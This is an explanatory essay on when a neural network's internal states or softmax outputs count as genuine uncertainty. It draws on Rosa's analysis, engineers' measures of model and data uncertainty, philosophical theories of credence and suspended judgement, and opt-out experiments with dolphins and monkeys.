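# When a machine's internal state counts as uncertainty

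## What does it mean to say that a machine is uncertain?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to turn one list of numbers into another. A network trained to name the animal in a photograph might output 0.85 for "bear", 0.12 for "zebra" and 0.03 for "dog". People who work with these networks usually read the first number as 85 per cent confidence, and many say that the network is fairly sure, though not certain, that the animal is a bear. This attributes the uncertainty to the network itself. On a more cautious interpretation, only the person looking at the output is uncertain, and the 0.85 helps them judge the odds, much as a barometer reading helps someone judge the chance of rain.

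Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, examines when the first reading would be right, and concludes that an output such as 0.85 is a state of uncertainty only if a larger system uses it as an uncertain agent would. To judge that conclusion, readers need a few terms for describing networks and more for describing minds.

### Units, weights and probabilities

A network consists of simple calculating units arranged in layers. When the network processes a picture, each unit takes a value called its activation. The activations of the first layer encode the picture. Each unit in a later layer multiplies every activation it receives by the weight of the connection it arrived through, adds up the products and turns the total into its own activation by a fixed rule. In the simplest designs, the activation switches from 0 to 1 once the total reaches a threshold. A layer's activations, listed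 in order, form an activation vector. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each new picture.

The numbers at the end look like probabilities because the last step makes them so. The network first produces a raw score x for each of its n possible answers, and a formula with the name softmax converts the scores:

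p(k) = exp(x_k) / [exp(x_1) + … + exp(x_n)]

Scores of 3.0, 1.0 and −0.2 for bear, zebra and dog have exponentials of about 20.1, 2.7 and 0.8. These add up to 23.6, so the output for "bear" is 20.1 divided by 23.6, or 0.85. The formula guarantees that the outputs are positive and sum to 1, but not that 85 per cent of the pictures with an output of 0.85 for "bear" show bears, a property researchers call calibration. It also leaves no room for an answer outside the list, so a network given a photograph of a teapot still divides a total of 1 among bear, zebra and dog.

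Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, all produce text one token at a time, as *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The network takes in the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, and feeds the longer text back in. The probabilities are therefore first of all estimates about text, though they may turn out to be something else as well.

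### Lacking the answer and being unsure

Rosa uses two examples to separate epistemic uncertainty, where a system's information fails to settle a question, from subjective uncertainty, where the system itself is unsure about it. Someone who is sure that aliens exist, on evidence that does not settle the matter, has epistemic uncertainty but no subjective uncertainty. Someone who doubts that they can learn Italian, although their evidence shows conclusively that they can, has only subjective uncertainty.

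The alien case has a counterpart in networks. Suppose engineers want to train a network to sort product reviews into sincere and sarcastic ones, and hire people to label the training examples. The labellers all agree that "This product sucks" is sincere, but they disagree about reviews that contain "Thanks a lot", because the words alone don't make clear what the writer meant. This is data uncertainty, which means that the examples themselves leave the answer open. A network trained on these examples may still classify a new "Thanks a lot" review as sincere, with no sign of the labellers' disagreement in its output, even though its information doesn't settle the question.

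Model uncertainty lies in what the network has learned. In Rosa's example, a network that sorts animals into mammals and non-mammals has been trained on too little data. It classifies some bears as mammals and leaves others unclassified, because its weights and thresholds do not encode the general fact that bears are mammals.

Rosa and most engineers use the word "epistemic" differently. Machine learning papers mostly call data uncertainty "aleatoric", from the Latin for dice, and reserve "epistemic" for model uncertainty. The review *Machine Learning* (2025), for example, ties epistemic uncertainty to uncertainty about a network's parameters after training. So the split among the labellers is a clear case of epistemic uncertainty for Rosa, but of aleatoric uncertainty for most engineers. Rosa notes in a footnote that what the machine learning papers call epistemic is roughly what *Can machines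 be uncertain?* calls subjective.

"Roughly" has a lot of work to do in that remark. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains the engineers' notion through a probability distribution over weights: many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and model uncertainty is the spread among them. A common way to estimate it is to train several networks and compare their outputs. The measure is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a sure thing, and the total splits in two:

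entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + disagreement

Two networks might classify the same photograph differently, with one giving "bear" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits measure the disagreement between the networks, which is the model uncertainty. Neither network outputs anything close to an even split. The uncertainty is a property of the pair, and an engineer with both networks on the same computer calculates it from their outputs.

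Conversely, a model with exactly the right probabilities has no epistemic uncertainty in the engineers' sense, even where it spreads those probabilities over several answers, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair has no epistemic uncertainty about the toss, but is completely unsure how the coin will land.

A second reason not to read a system's own stance off these measurements is that the split between chance and ignorance depends on who does the analysis. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, whose result is pure chance in a model that ignores the coin's physical state and a matter of ignorance in a model that includes it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls the split a modelling convention. If a network has a stance of its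 own on whether the animal is a bear, that stance should not change when an analyst picks a different model class. The usual explanation of the epistemic part, that more data would remove it, also fails in general. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this with a case in which a hidden binary variable determines the answer. Ordinary data carry no information about that variable, so no amount of them reduces the uncertainty, but one observation of a different kind removes it entirely. In what follows, "epistemic" keeps Rosa's meaning.

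### Credence: in the head or in the choices?

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a person whose credence, or subjective probability, that it will rain today is 0.25. Decision theory combines credences with utilities, which represent how much an agent values each outcome, and treats an act as rational if no alternative has a higher expected utility.

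*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) illustrates this with Franz, who leaves his office for a Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that there is some at Starbucks and none in the office. Suppose, using invented numbers, that coffee is worth 10 to him and avoiding the walk is worth 3. He should then go if his credence that Starbucks has coffee is above 0.3, and stay at his desk if it is only 0.2.

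Mentalists hold that the credence in this explanation is a real psychological state that helps to cause the walk. Behaviourists hold that it is a construct, only a compact way to describe a pattern of choices. They can cite a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which shows that if an agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, such as transitivity, then there is exactly one credence function, with a utility function that is unique up to the choice of scale, on which the agent maximises expected utility. In a simplified version that uses bets, if a person is indifferent between 25 pence for certain and a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, their credence in rain is 0.25, assuming that each extra penny is worth the same to them over such small sums.

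Dietrich and List defend mentalism by comparison with other sciences. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, even if choices were the only evidence for credences, a theory of credences could be about more than choices, just as physics is about electrons that nobody sees directly. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, agrees when the aim is to describe what agents do, but argues that advice on how they ought to choose requires the behaviourist reading. Thoma (2021) takes the economists' side more fully in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, arguing that the mentalist reading commits decision theory to doubtful claims about the mental causes of choice, which do not fit unreflective decisions or many deliberate ones.

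The behaviourist has almost no evidence about whether the bear classifier is uncertain, since the classifier does not choose between bets or anything else. If it were connected to a campsite alarm, there would be choices, or something close to them, but they would belong to the alarm system as a whole. The mentalist can look inside the network, but then has to explain what would make a number in it a credence. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who ascribe degrees of confidence to language models generally mean it in the mentalist sense. These researchers seldom offer a record of consistent choices as evidence, and they expect the credences to help explain the model's internal processing, which a summary of its choices could not do. Keeling and Street claim only that it is "plausible" that such credences exist.

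### States that are what they do

The usual answer to the mentalist's problem is functionalism, the view that a mental state's causes and effects make it the kind of state it is. A belief that it is raining typically arises from seeing or hearing rain and leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. Any state with those causes and effects is that belief, whatever it is made of. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and Keeling and Street note that talk of credences in language models depends on it, because a human credence would be a state of neurons and a model's credence would be a state of a computation. Unlike behaviourism, functionalism counts internal causes and effects as well as outward ones, so two programs with the same outputs could have different mental states.

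An older line of thought starts with an interpreter. In the 1970s Donald Davidson asked how this interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone, a project he called "radical interpretation". Daniel Dennett later described the "intentional stance", in which an observer explains and predicts what a system does by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the person, which is much more evidence than Davidson allowed.

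If a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation ascribes to it, the distinction between the network's own doubt and doubt that an observer reads into it becomes less sharp. The distinction doesn't disappear, because an interpretation has to make sense of what the system does, and calling a system very doubtful makes little sense if it never hesitates or checks.

Chalmers extends Lewis's project to AI. The interpreter now starts from the computational facts about a network, such as its weights, activations and training history, and tries to derive the network's propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition (something true or false), such as believing it, wanting it to be true or having a credence of 0.8 in it. Chalmers calls the programme propositional interpretability and distinguishes it from the search for concepts inside networks. Finding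 that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active doesn't settle whether the network represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even when the proposition is clear, the network could hold it as a goal or as a prediction.

The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. One entry in Chalmers's sample log, for a chess program, records a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win. Chalmers expects passing judgements to show up in activations and standing beliefs in weights. Researchers can read every weight and activation, whereas Lewis's interpreter could never really have had all the physical facts about another person. But researchers have no agreed theory of which computational facts make a state a credence of 0.8, and without one nobody can say whether the classifier's 0.85 belongs in the log.

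### Attitudes without consciousness, or without minds

None of this requires a view on whether machines feel anything. Rosa sets consciousness aside and asks what roles a state plays. Chalmers gives a reason for doing so. It is much harder to get from computational facts to conscious experience than to attitudes, and if attitudes are defined by their function, there may be no gap between them and the computational facts. Keeling and Street add that a functionalist about credences need not be a functionalist about experience. Similarly, in technical work, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent an AI system's beliefs as a causal model of its environment in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, and take no position on whether the system has a mind.

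Some researchers connect this kind of uncertainty with experience. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes an agent that has access only to its own sensory and active states and must infer from them what its surroundings are like and what it most needs. The agent makes these inferences from its own perspective and is uncertain about them, and the paper proposes that "on this specific basis" it could have subjective experiences. The proposal depends on a particular theory of what feelings are. Someone who rejects that theory can still agree that the agent is uncertain, so "subjective" in Rosa's sense does not imply experience.

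A more radical objection is that machines have no beliefs or doubts at all. On this view, beliefs and doubts are mental states, so a system without a mind has none, and calling a network uncertain is a figure of speech. *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (2022) supports this by arguing that rules for handling symbols are enough to explain what the machines do, so nobody needs to assume that they have mental states. Its conclusion concerns the systems of its day, and the paper allows that subjective properties might emerge in very complex ones. The argument might also rule out human beliefs, since a complete account of a person's neurons might predict that person's movements without mentioning belief. Chalmers replies to arguments of this type that a purely algorithmic explanation may be too complicated for people to follow, and that it can predict an action without giving the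 reason for it. This reply shows that attitudes are useful in explanation, but a behaviourist could accept that and still deny that they are real inner states.

In his other reply, Chalmers lets the objector reserve "belief" and "desire" for things with minds, and speaks instead of generalised propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat has these attitudes, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. By this standard, networks plainly have attitudes of some kind, but it does not follow that they have doubts. An ordinary thermostat has no state that could pass for being unsure of the temperature. An engineer could add one, such as a second reading that accurately gives the likely error of the first, and still leave the heating to switch on and off exactly as before, so that nothing the thermostat did would depend on the new reading.

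## Where in a neural network could uncertainty be found?

A thermostat with an error reading has one place where an engineer could look for doubt. A neural network has two, its weights and its activations. Rosa recognises uncertainty in both. It is distributed when the weights and thresholds of the whole network carry it, and point-wise when one particular activation vector in the output layer does. (The abstract of *Can machines be uncertain?* has "discrete" for "point-wise".)

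Uncertainty can also be either probabilistic or categorical. Probabilistic uncertainty is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Categorical uncertainty has no degrees, because the system has a question but no answer. An output vector that gives 0.2 to "bear" and 0.1 to "zebra" is point-wise and probabilistic, while one that stands for the question "Is this review sarcastic or sincere?" is point-wise and categorical. A network whose weights leave open whether all bears are mammals has distributed, categorical uncertainty. Rosa also allows for distributed probabilities but does not work through an example. One example might be a network that gives "mammal" about 0.7 for every picture of a bear. Each output would be about a single bear, and only the weights would represent the 0.7 confidence about bears in general.

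An observer cannot tell what the numbers in a vector stand for without knowing how the engineers designed the network. In one layout that Rosa describes, each output unit stands for a different proposition, and its activation is the confidence in that proposition. In another, the first units together spell out a proposition, and the last one gives the confidence in it. A 0.6 in the last position is therefore a degree of confidence under both layouts, but the proposition it applies to differs.

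### The network that has not learned about bears

The distributed case is the hardest to picture because no single number represents the uncertainty. The undertrained animal classifier calls some bears mammals and leaves others unclassified. Each output is about one animal, and no unit represents the general claim that all bears are mammals. Rosa works out the network's stance on that claim from what the network would do with every input it registers as a bear.

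| Verdicts on the bears | The network's stance on "all bears are mammals" |
|---|---|
| "Mammal" for every bear | Yes |
| "Non-mammal" for at least one bear | No |
| "Mammal" for some, no verdict on the rest, "non-mammal" for none | Uncertain |

One "non-mammal" verdict is enough for a "no" because a single counterexample refutes a generalisation. Rosa holds that in that case the weights encode the false claim that not all bears are mammals, so the network is mistaken, not unsure. The "mammal" verdicts in the bottom row do not settle whether all bears are mammals, because the network also lacks the information that if one bear is a mammal, they all are. A zoologist has that information and so can draw the general conclusion from a single bear.

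Under this strict rule, if a network classifies 99,999 bears correctly but labels one, half hidden behind a tree, a non-mammal, it holds that not all bears are mammals. It seems more natural to say that it misclassified one picture. The rule treats the separate classifications as if the network had combined them into a general view, but nothing in a plain classifier does that.

Whether a bear can go unclassified depends on the output layer. If the layer has a single unit, which can only be 1 for "mammal" or 0 for "non-mammal", every animal is classified as one or the other, and the bottom row of the table can never occur. Rosa mentions two alternatives: the unit could have a third value, such as 0.5, or the network could have two output units, with <1, 1> for "mammal", <1, 0> for "non-mammal" and the remaining combinations for neither. So two networks could have the same meagre training and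 the same weights up to the last layer, yet one would be uncertain whether bears are mammals while the other would be certain that they are not.

A system that lacks an answer to a question isn't necessarily uncertain about it. The animal classifier has no information about where you are now, but nobody would call it uncertain about that. According to Rosa, a network can be uncertain about a question only if its designers built it to address that question, which requires, for example, inputs that can carry relevant information. Philosophers face the same problem with things that aren't people. *Why Suspend Judging?* (Friedman, 2017) quotes Ralph Wedgwood's remark that "even rocks and numbers" believe neither a proposition nor its negation.

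The condition is easy to apply to a network with one job, but a network doesn't address a question just because its inputs are relevant to it. A photograph of a bear in front of the Eiffel Tower carries plenty of information about where the photographer was, yet a network that only identifies animals doesn't address that question. The condition is much harder to apply to a large language model, which was trained to predict text on every subject. If only the training task counts, the model addresses just the question of which token comes next. Otherwise, it addresses almost any question that someone could type.

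### Wondering without a list of answers

Rosa argues that some uncertainty is an interrogative attitude, whose content is a question and not a proposition. Rosa's example is Maria, who wonders what the largest planet is but does not know the candidate answers. Someone who had heard of Jupiter and Saturn might have a credence of 0.6 in one and 0.3 in the other. Maria has no such propositions to divide her confidence among, yet she is clearly uncertain. Rosa uses her case as a counterexample to the common view that uncertainty is just having credences between 0 and 1. Unlike Maria, the network that has to divide a total of 1 among "bear", "zebra" and "dog" has a complete list of answers, which its designers gave it.

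A symbolic program shows what an interrogative attitude could be in a machine. For example, a doctor might ask a diagnostic program whether patient a has disease D. The program writes the question as a formula, ?D(a), and searches its knowledge base for premises that imply either D(a) or its negation. If it finds none and adds ?D(a) to its model of the world, Rosa counts it as uncertain, even if it cannot handle probabilities. If the search succeeds, the program was explicitly uncertain only until the search ended, and it implicitly had the answer all along.

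Rosa proposes that uncertainty in a neural network could be found in output vectors that encode sentences such as "Are bears mammals?" A quiz machine can output questions without wondering about any of them, so encoding a question can't be enough. Rosa also adds a requirement about what the rest of the system does with the vector.

The idea of attitudes to questions comes from work on suspended judgement, the state of someone who is neutral on a matter. Friedman starts from grammar. People suspend judgement about whether it will rain, but nobody "suspends judgement that it will rain". With a yes-or-no question, one could still say that the attitude is to a pair of propositions, rain and no rain, but it is much less clear which propositions are involved when someone suspends judgement about why grass is green. Friedman also holds that suspending judgement about a question means having it on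 one's research agenda. This usually makes a person at least minimally sensitive to information that bears on the question, but doesn't require them to actively investigate it.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers extends attitudes of this kind to animals. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* illustrates this with a female chimpanzee who hears the second-ranking male threaten the leader. One group of neurons represents a win for the leader and another a win for the challenger. Each suppresses the other, so neither reaches the level of activity at which she would form a prediction. As a result, she forms a desire-like attitude with the content "who will win" and looks up to watch. A network that classifies pictures of animals could fail in much the same way, with neither "mammal" nor "non-mammal" reaching its threshold, but a plain classifier would go on to the next picture.

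### Credences again, or beliefs about oneself?

There are two ways to resist attitudes of this kind. One is to say that suspending judgement is the same thing as having a credence in some middle range, which Friedman explicitly leaves open. *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (Del Rio 2022) argues that no range works. A range containing only 0.5 is too narrow. In a large lottery with one more winning ticket than losing tickets, a ticket holder's credence in winning should be slightly above 0.5, and they can surely still suspend judgement.

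A wider range runs into an argument that del Rio takes from Friedman. If someone has no evidence about ten unrelated propositions and gives each a credence of 0.5, their credence that all ten are true is 0.5 to the power of ten, or about 0.001, and their credence that at least one is true is about 0.999. They have no evidence about these combinations either, so they may suspend judgement on them too. With more propositions the credences become more extreme, until the range has to include everything between 0 and 1, which leaves only a credence of 1 for belief. But it seems reasonable to believe that a particular ticket will lose a fair raffle with a million tickets, although the chance of that is only 0.999999.

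This is a strong argument about suspended judgement, but uncertainty is a broader notion. Someone who believes that the ticket will lose can still be very slightly uncertain about it, so a defender of credences could concede that they don't explain suspended judgement and still use them to explain uncertainty. Maria is a harder case for this defender, who might reply that she has some relevant credences, perhaps a low one that the Earth is the largest planet. But she would then need an attitude to at least one possible answer, and she can apparently wonder which planet is largest before she has any.

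The other way to resist is to say that Maria's uncertainty is her belief that she does not know what the largest planet is, which has an ordinary proposition as its content. Masny (2020), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, tentatively proposes that someone suspends judgement about a proposition if they neither believe nor disbelieve it, believe that they do neither, and intend to reach a judgement. Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, similarly analyses curiosity as a desire to come to know something for its own sake, and notes that it sounds incoherent to say someone is curious why dogs bark but has no desire to know. If uncertainty worked like this, a network would have to represent its own states to be uncertain, and the bear classifier has no such representation.

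Friedman and Carruthers object that this demands too much of animals, which seem to be curious without being able to think about their own knowledge. Masny replies that the evidence is mixed, citing studies that suggest seven-month-old infants, crows and chimpanzees keep track of what others believe. Everyday descriptions of curious animals are weak evidence, because people also ascribe intentions and emotions to robots.

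Carruthers faces a related difficulty, because something has to trigger the chimpanzee's curiosity. If she must first recognize her own ignorance, his account again requires a belief about oneself. He first answered that ignorance can cause curiosity without anything in the animal representing that ignorance. He later proposed a separate neural signal that represents ignorance but serves only to trigger curiosity, without any model of a mind. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* instead proposes that curiosity makes exploring attractive, so the animal needs neither a question nor a thought about its own knowledge. A rat pup in a new maze loses interest gradually, whereas the first landmark it finds would already answer a simple question about what is nearby.

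These theories give little support to treating the bear network's distributed uncertainty as an attitude to a question. Rosa calls this uncertainty purely interrogative because it is not equivalent to encoding any particular piece of information. But apart from its effects, it is just the absence of an answer in a network built to give one. Friedman argues that in people an absence is not enough for such an attitude, even with an added condition such as having considered the matter. The stored formula ?D(a) is a much better candidate, since something in the program at least stands for the question.

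### Is model uncertainty always the network's own?

Rosa nevertheless claims that whenever a network has model uncertainty, the network itself is uncertain. This is nearly true by definition, because Rosa takes model uncertainty to be the absence of information in the weights and thresholds, and in a network built to address the question, distributed uncertainty is that same absence. The same does not hold for data uncertainty, as the network that classified an ambiguous review as sincere shows.

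Engineers use the term "model uncertainty" differently, and in their sense the claim is false. They would say that an undertrained network with a single 0-or-1 output has a lot of model uncertainty, because another network trained on the same data could easily have given different verdicts on the same bears. Rosa would say that it has none, because it gives a verdict on everything.

Engineers can estimate model uncertainty by measuring how much a group of networks, called an ensemble, disagrees. The networks often start training from different random weights. Suppose five networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 that an animal is a mammal. The average probability is 0.56, which has an entropy of 0.99 bits. The entropies of the five individual outputs average 0.75 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.24 bits. No single network contains this disagreement. If a program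 collected the five outputs and used the spread among them, the uncertainty might belong to the whole arrangement, but it would not be a state of any one network.

Networks can also agree when each is undecided. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* reports an experiment in which a hidden variable makes the right probability for an answer either 0.9 or 0.1, and the training data don't reveal which. The best prediction is 0.5, and with enough training all eight networks in the experiment come close to it. As training increased 3,000-fold, their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the quantity that disagreement was supposed to estimate stayed at 0.368 nats. An engineer who relied on this measure would conclude that almost no model uncertainty was left, even though each network was dividing its probability about evenly between two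 answers.

Disagreement can also be too high. For simple linear models that fit their training data perfectly, the same paper proves that the spread of predictions on a new input comes entirely from the random weights at the start of training. Doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance of the predictions, even with the same data. It would be strange if one network's uncertainty depended on the scale an engineer chose for the other networks' starting weights.

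Researchers also dispute the division between data and model uncertainty. If the two were separate, measures of data uncertainty should be better at finding examples on which human labellers disagree, and measures of model uncertainty should be better at spotting inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Position* (2025) describes results in which both kinds of measure did about equally well at both tasks, and concludes that no exact split is possible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes much of the confusion to vocabulary, because researchers have only two categories for many concepts.

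Model uncertainty can also mean Rosa's absence of information, which an ensemble does not measure. To find it, an engineer would have to run a single network on many pictures of bears and record which ones it left unclassified.

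## What must a state do to count as uncertainty?

A network may leave a picture of a bear unclassified because it has learned too little about bears or because one of its output units is stuck, and the output is the same in both cases. Further training would help in the first case but not the second, so an engineer who wants to tell them apart has to find out what changes the output and what the output changes. For Rosa, a state counts as uncertainty only if it has such effects. This applies a requirement that the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out in 1975, that a stored sentence is a belief or an intention only if it has the causal powers of one.

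Rosa mentions some typical effects of uncertainty, such as hesitating over a decision and hedging an assertion, without attempting a full list. Decision theory and experiments on animals supply others, which makes five candidates:

| Criterion | What it requires | How to test it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Confidence in one proposition fits confidence in related ones | Ask about the negation, or about two propositions together | A system that gives 0.9 both to rain and to no rain |
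| Revision | Confidence changes when relevant evidence arrives | Supply evidence for or against | A label that reads "85 per cent sure" whatever happens |
| Sensitivity to stakes | The same confidence leads to different choices when mistakes cost more | Keep the evidence fixed and change the payoffs | An alarm with a fixed cut-off |
| Seeking information | The system looks or asks when the answer is worth the cost | Offer a useful clue at a price | A camera that takes a picture every minute |
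| Not committing | The system hedges, waits or declines | Offer a way out of answering | A classifier that always names an animal |

### Coherence and revision

Suppose a diagnostic program stores a proposition p with a confidence of 0.9. If a doctor asks about not-p, the program should answer 0.1. It should not answer 1, because being sure that p is false rules out being uncertain about p. If the program also stores q with a confidence of 0.8, and treats p and q as independent, its confidence that both are true should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Rosa counts the program as implicitly uncertain about the pair even before it multiplies, because the calculation requires no new information. A program that stored only comparisons, without numbers, would also be uncertain about p as long as it ranked p above one proposition and below another.

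A program that answered 0.6 instead of 0.72 would have miscalculated, but it would still be uncertain about the pair. Rosa says in a footnote that obeying the laws of probability is not essential here, and human credences don't obey them perfectly either.

Passing the test can also mean little. The bear classifier's outputs always add up to 1, so 0.85 for "bear" leaves 0.15 for everything else, whatever the network has learned. An insurer's spreadsheet would also pass, and nobody thinks it is unsure whether there will be a fire. Coherence is informative only when the design does not guarantee it, as in a system that handles "Is this a bear?" and "Is this something other than a bear?" as separate questions.

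The standard rule for revision is conditionalisation: after learning some evidence, a person's new credence in a proposition should equal their old credence in it given that evidence. Imagine that a doctor is 0.9 confident that a patient has a disease, and that a test then comes back negative. If 10 per cent of people with the disease test negative, and 90 per cent of people without it, the new credence is

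(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

A plain classifier cannot do anything like this. Given a second, sharper photograph of the same animal, it computes a new output without using the old 0.85. Language models come closer, because earlier parts of a conversation affect what they calculate later. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses this kind of revision but leaves open whether it should be a condition for ascribing beliefs to a model. Even for people, some philosophers deny that rationality requires any particular relation between what someone believes today and what they believed yesterday. But a confidence of 0.85 that no evidence could ever change would be hard to distinguish from the label in the table.

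### Acting, asking and the price of a mistake

Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, proposed in 1926 that the degree of a belief is roughly the extent to which the believer is prepared to act on it. Suppose that someone gains G by acting on a proposition if it is true, loses L if it is false, and neither gains nor loses by doing nothing. If their credence is c, they should act when

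c × G > (1 − c) × L, which is the same as c > L / (G + L)

Suppose a forager is 0.95 confident that a mushroom is edible, and a good meal is worth 1. If a mistake would give her a stomach ache, worth −10, she needs to be more than 10/11 confident, or about 0.91, so she should eat the mushroom. If a mistake would destroy her liver, worth −1,000, she needs to be more than about 0.999 confident, so she should leave it alone. Her confidence is the same in both cases. Someone completely certain that the mushroom was edible would eat it however bad a mistake would be, so a choice that changes when only the stakes change is good evidence of doubt.

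Ramsey applied the same reasoning to seeking information. A traveller at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is right, then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. Suppose that the wrong road would add an hour to his journey and that the detour takes ten minutes. If the stranger is sure to know the way, the detour is worth taking when the traveller's chance of being wrong is more than one in six, or when his credence in his road is below about 0.83. A traveller who is willing to walk further to ask must therefore be less sure of his road.

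Children and monkeys behave in broadly this way. In *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012) asked young children whether colours were more pink or more blue. The children could ask for help, and did so most often when the colour was near the midpoint. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* describes a test in which free-ranging monkeys could look to find out where food was. Some looked less when looking took more effort, and others looked more when the food was better, but only one monkey did both. They also sometimes looked when they remembered where the food was. If a state had to be sensitive to both effort and food quality to count as uncertainty, only one of these macaques would ever have been unsure about the food, which is hard to believe.

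Choices make a poor definition of credence because they depend on what an agent wants as well as what it believes. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raised this objection to betting definitions in 2007. People who dislike gambling refuse bets that their credences favour. The offer of a bet can also change the credence it is supposed to measure. For example, someone who stands to win £1,000 by finishing a marathon has a new reason to finish it. They also imagine a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He might think that rain is more likely than not, but no bet would tempt him. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that credences cannot be defined in terms of preferences, although preferences are usually evidence about them.

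A state can represent a probability without being a credence. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends the view that a credence is a thought about how strongly the evidence supports a proposition. In the main objection, Amy has learned from a mathematician that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. She knows that her evidence settles the matter, so the probability of arrival on that evidence is either 0 or 1. She cannot tell which, and a credence near 0.5 seems reasonable, although she does not believe that the evidence supports arrival to degree 0.5. Lennertz replies that she can accept a middling probability as a guide to action without believing that it is the true one. Both the objection and the reply test the theory by asking whether thoughts about probability play the same role as credences, and Lennertz treats this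 as a condition the theory must meet. The same test applies to a weather program that stores "probability of rain: 0.5". The entry might record how often it rains in May, and it could count as the program's own uncertainty about today only because of how the program uses it.

### Animals that decline to answer

Opting out is the easiest of the five criteria to test in a creature that cannot speak. *Animal Metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009) reviews the experiments, which began with a bottlenose dolphin that David Smith's group tested in 1995. The dolphin had to give one response to a tone of exactly 2,100 hertz and another to any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. A third response let him opt out by replacing the tone with an easier one. He used it most for tones about 14 hertz below 2,100, where he could barely hear the difference. He swam fast to the paddles on easy trials,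 but slowed down and wavered near his limit.

Associative learning is a simpler explanation. Tones just below 2,100 hertz had often led to errors, and errors led to a timeout, whereas the third response led to an easy trial. The dolphin could have learned to avoid those tones as animals learn to avoid anything unpleasant, without being in doubt about their pitch. In many later experiments, animals received a reward for opting out, so they had a reason to do it that was unrelated to confidence. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes one such experiment by Kiani and colleagues, in which monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and, on some trials, could take a smaller but certain reward instead. If the certain reward is worth 0.7 of the full one, a monkey should take it when its confidence is below 0.7, but it might also just have learned that the certain reward is the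 better choice when the dots look a particular way.

Experimenters responded by removing the cues that such learning needs. In one test, rhesus monkeys saw two rectangles filled with lit pixels and judged whether they were equally dense. The overall density varied from trial to trial, so difficulty wasn't tied to a particular picture. The monkeys still opted out mostly when the two densities were hard to tell apart, and their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of humans. Other monkeys took memory tests in which every image was equally likely to be right or wrong, and declined when their memory was poor. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, rhesus monkeys also tend to decline after longer delays, and when the experimenter has given them no image to remember. In an experiment with two monkeys, opting out brought no reward and led only to the next randomly chosen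 trial, but the monkeys still opted out most on the hardest judgements.

The most telling result comes from a 2006 experiment in which Smith's group asked two monkeys to judge whether boxes of pixels were sparse or dense, and let them opt out of any trial. The monkeys received no feedback until the end of a block of trials, when all the rewards came first and then all the timeouts, so they could not connect either with a particular box. One monkey still opted out in a sensible pattern. There were 26 densities, and the correct boundary lay between 13 and 14, but he placed it at about 9. When he chose to answer, he was right 95 per cent of the time at density 6 and only 24 per cent of the time at density 13, which he usually took for dense. Yet he opted out equally often at both. An animal that avoided whatever had brought it timeouts would have opted out far more at 13. He opted out most around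 9, where his own judgement changed from sparse to dense, so his opting out tracked his indecision rather than his errors.

Sceptics can answer that a faint memory or a near-tie is itself a stimulus inside the animal, and that the monkey has learned to respond to it. The cue might even be bodily. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* discusses wavering, which an animal could feel and treat as a signal. Smith and colleagues object that if every inner state counts as a stimulus, the most reflective human doubt becomes a conditioned response too. A functionalist can accept the sceptics' description. An inner state that varies with how close a decision is, and makes the animal decline when the decision is very close, has much of the role of uncertainty, whatever kind of learning connected the state to the response.

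Part of the disagreement is about metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mind. Uncertainty may not require metacognition any more than curiosity does. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* mentions a proposal by Carruthers and Williams that animals monitor feelings, such as uncertainty and effort, rather than their own thoughts.

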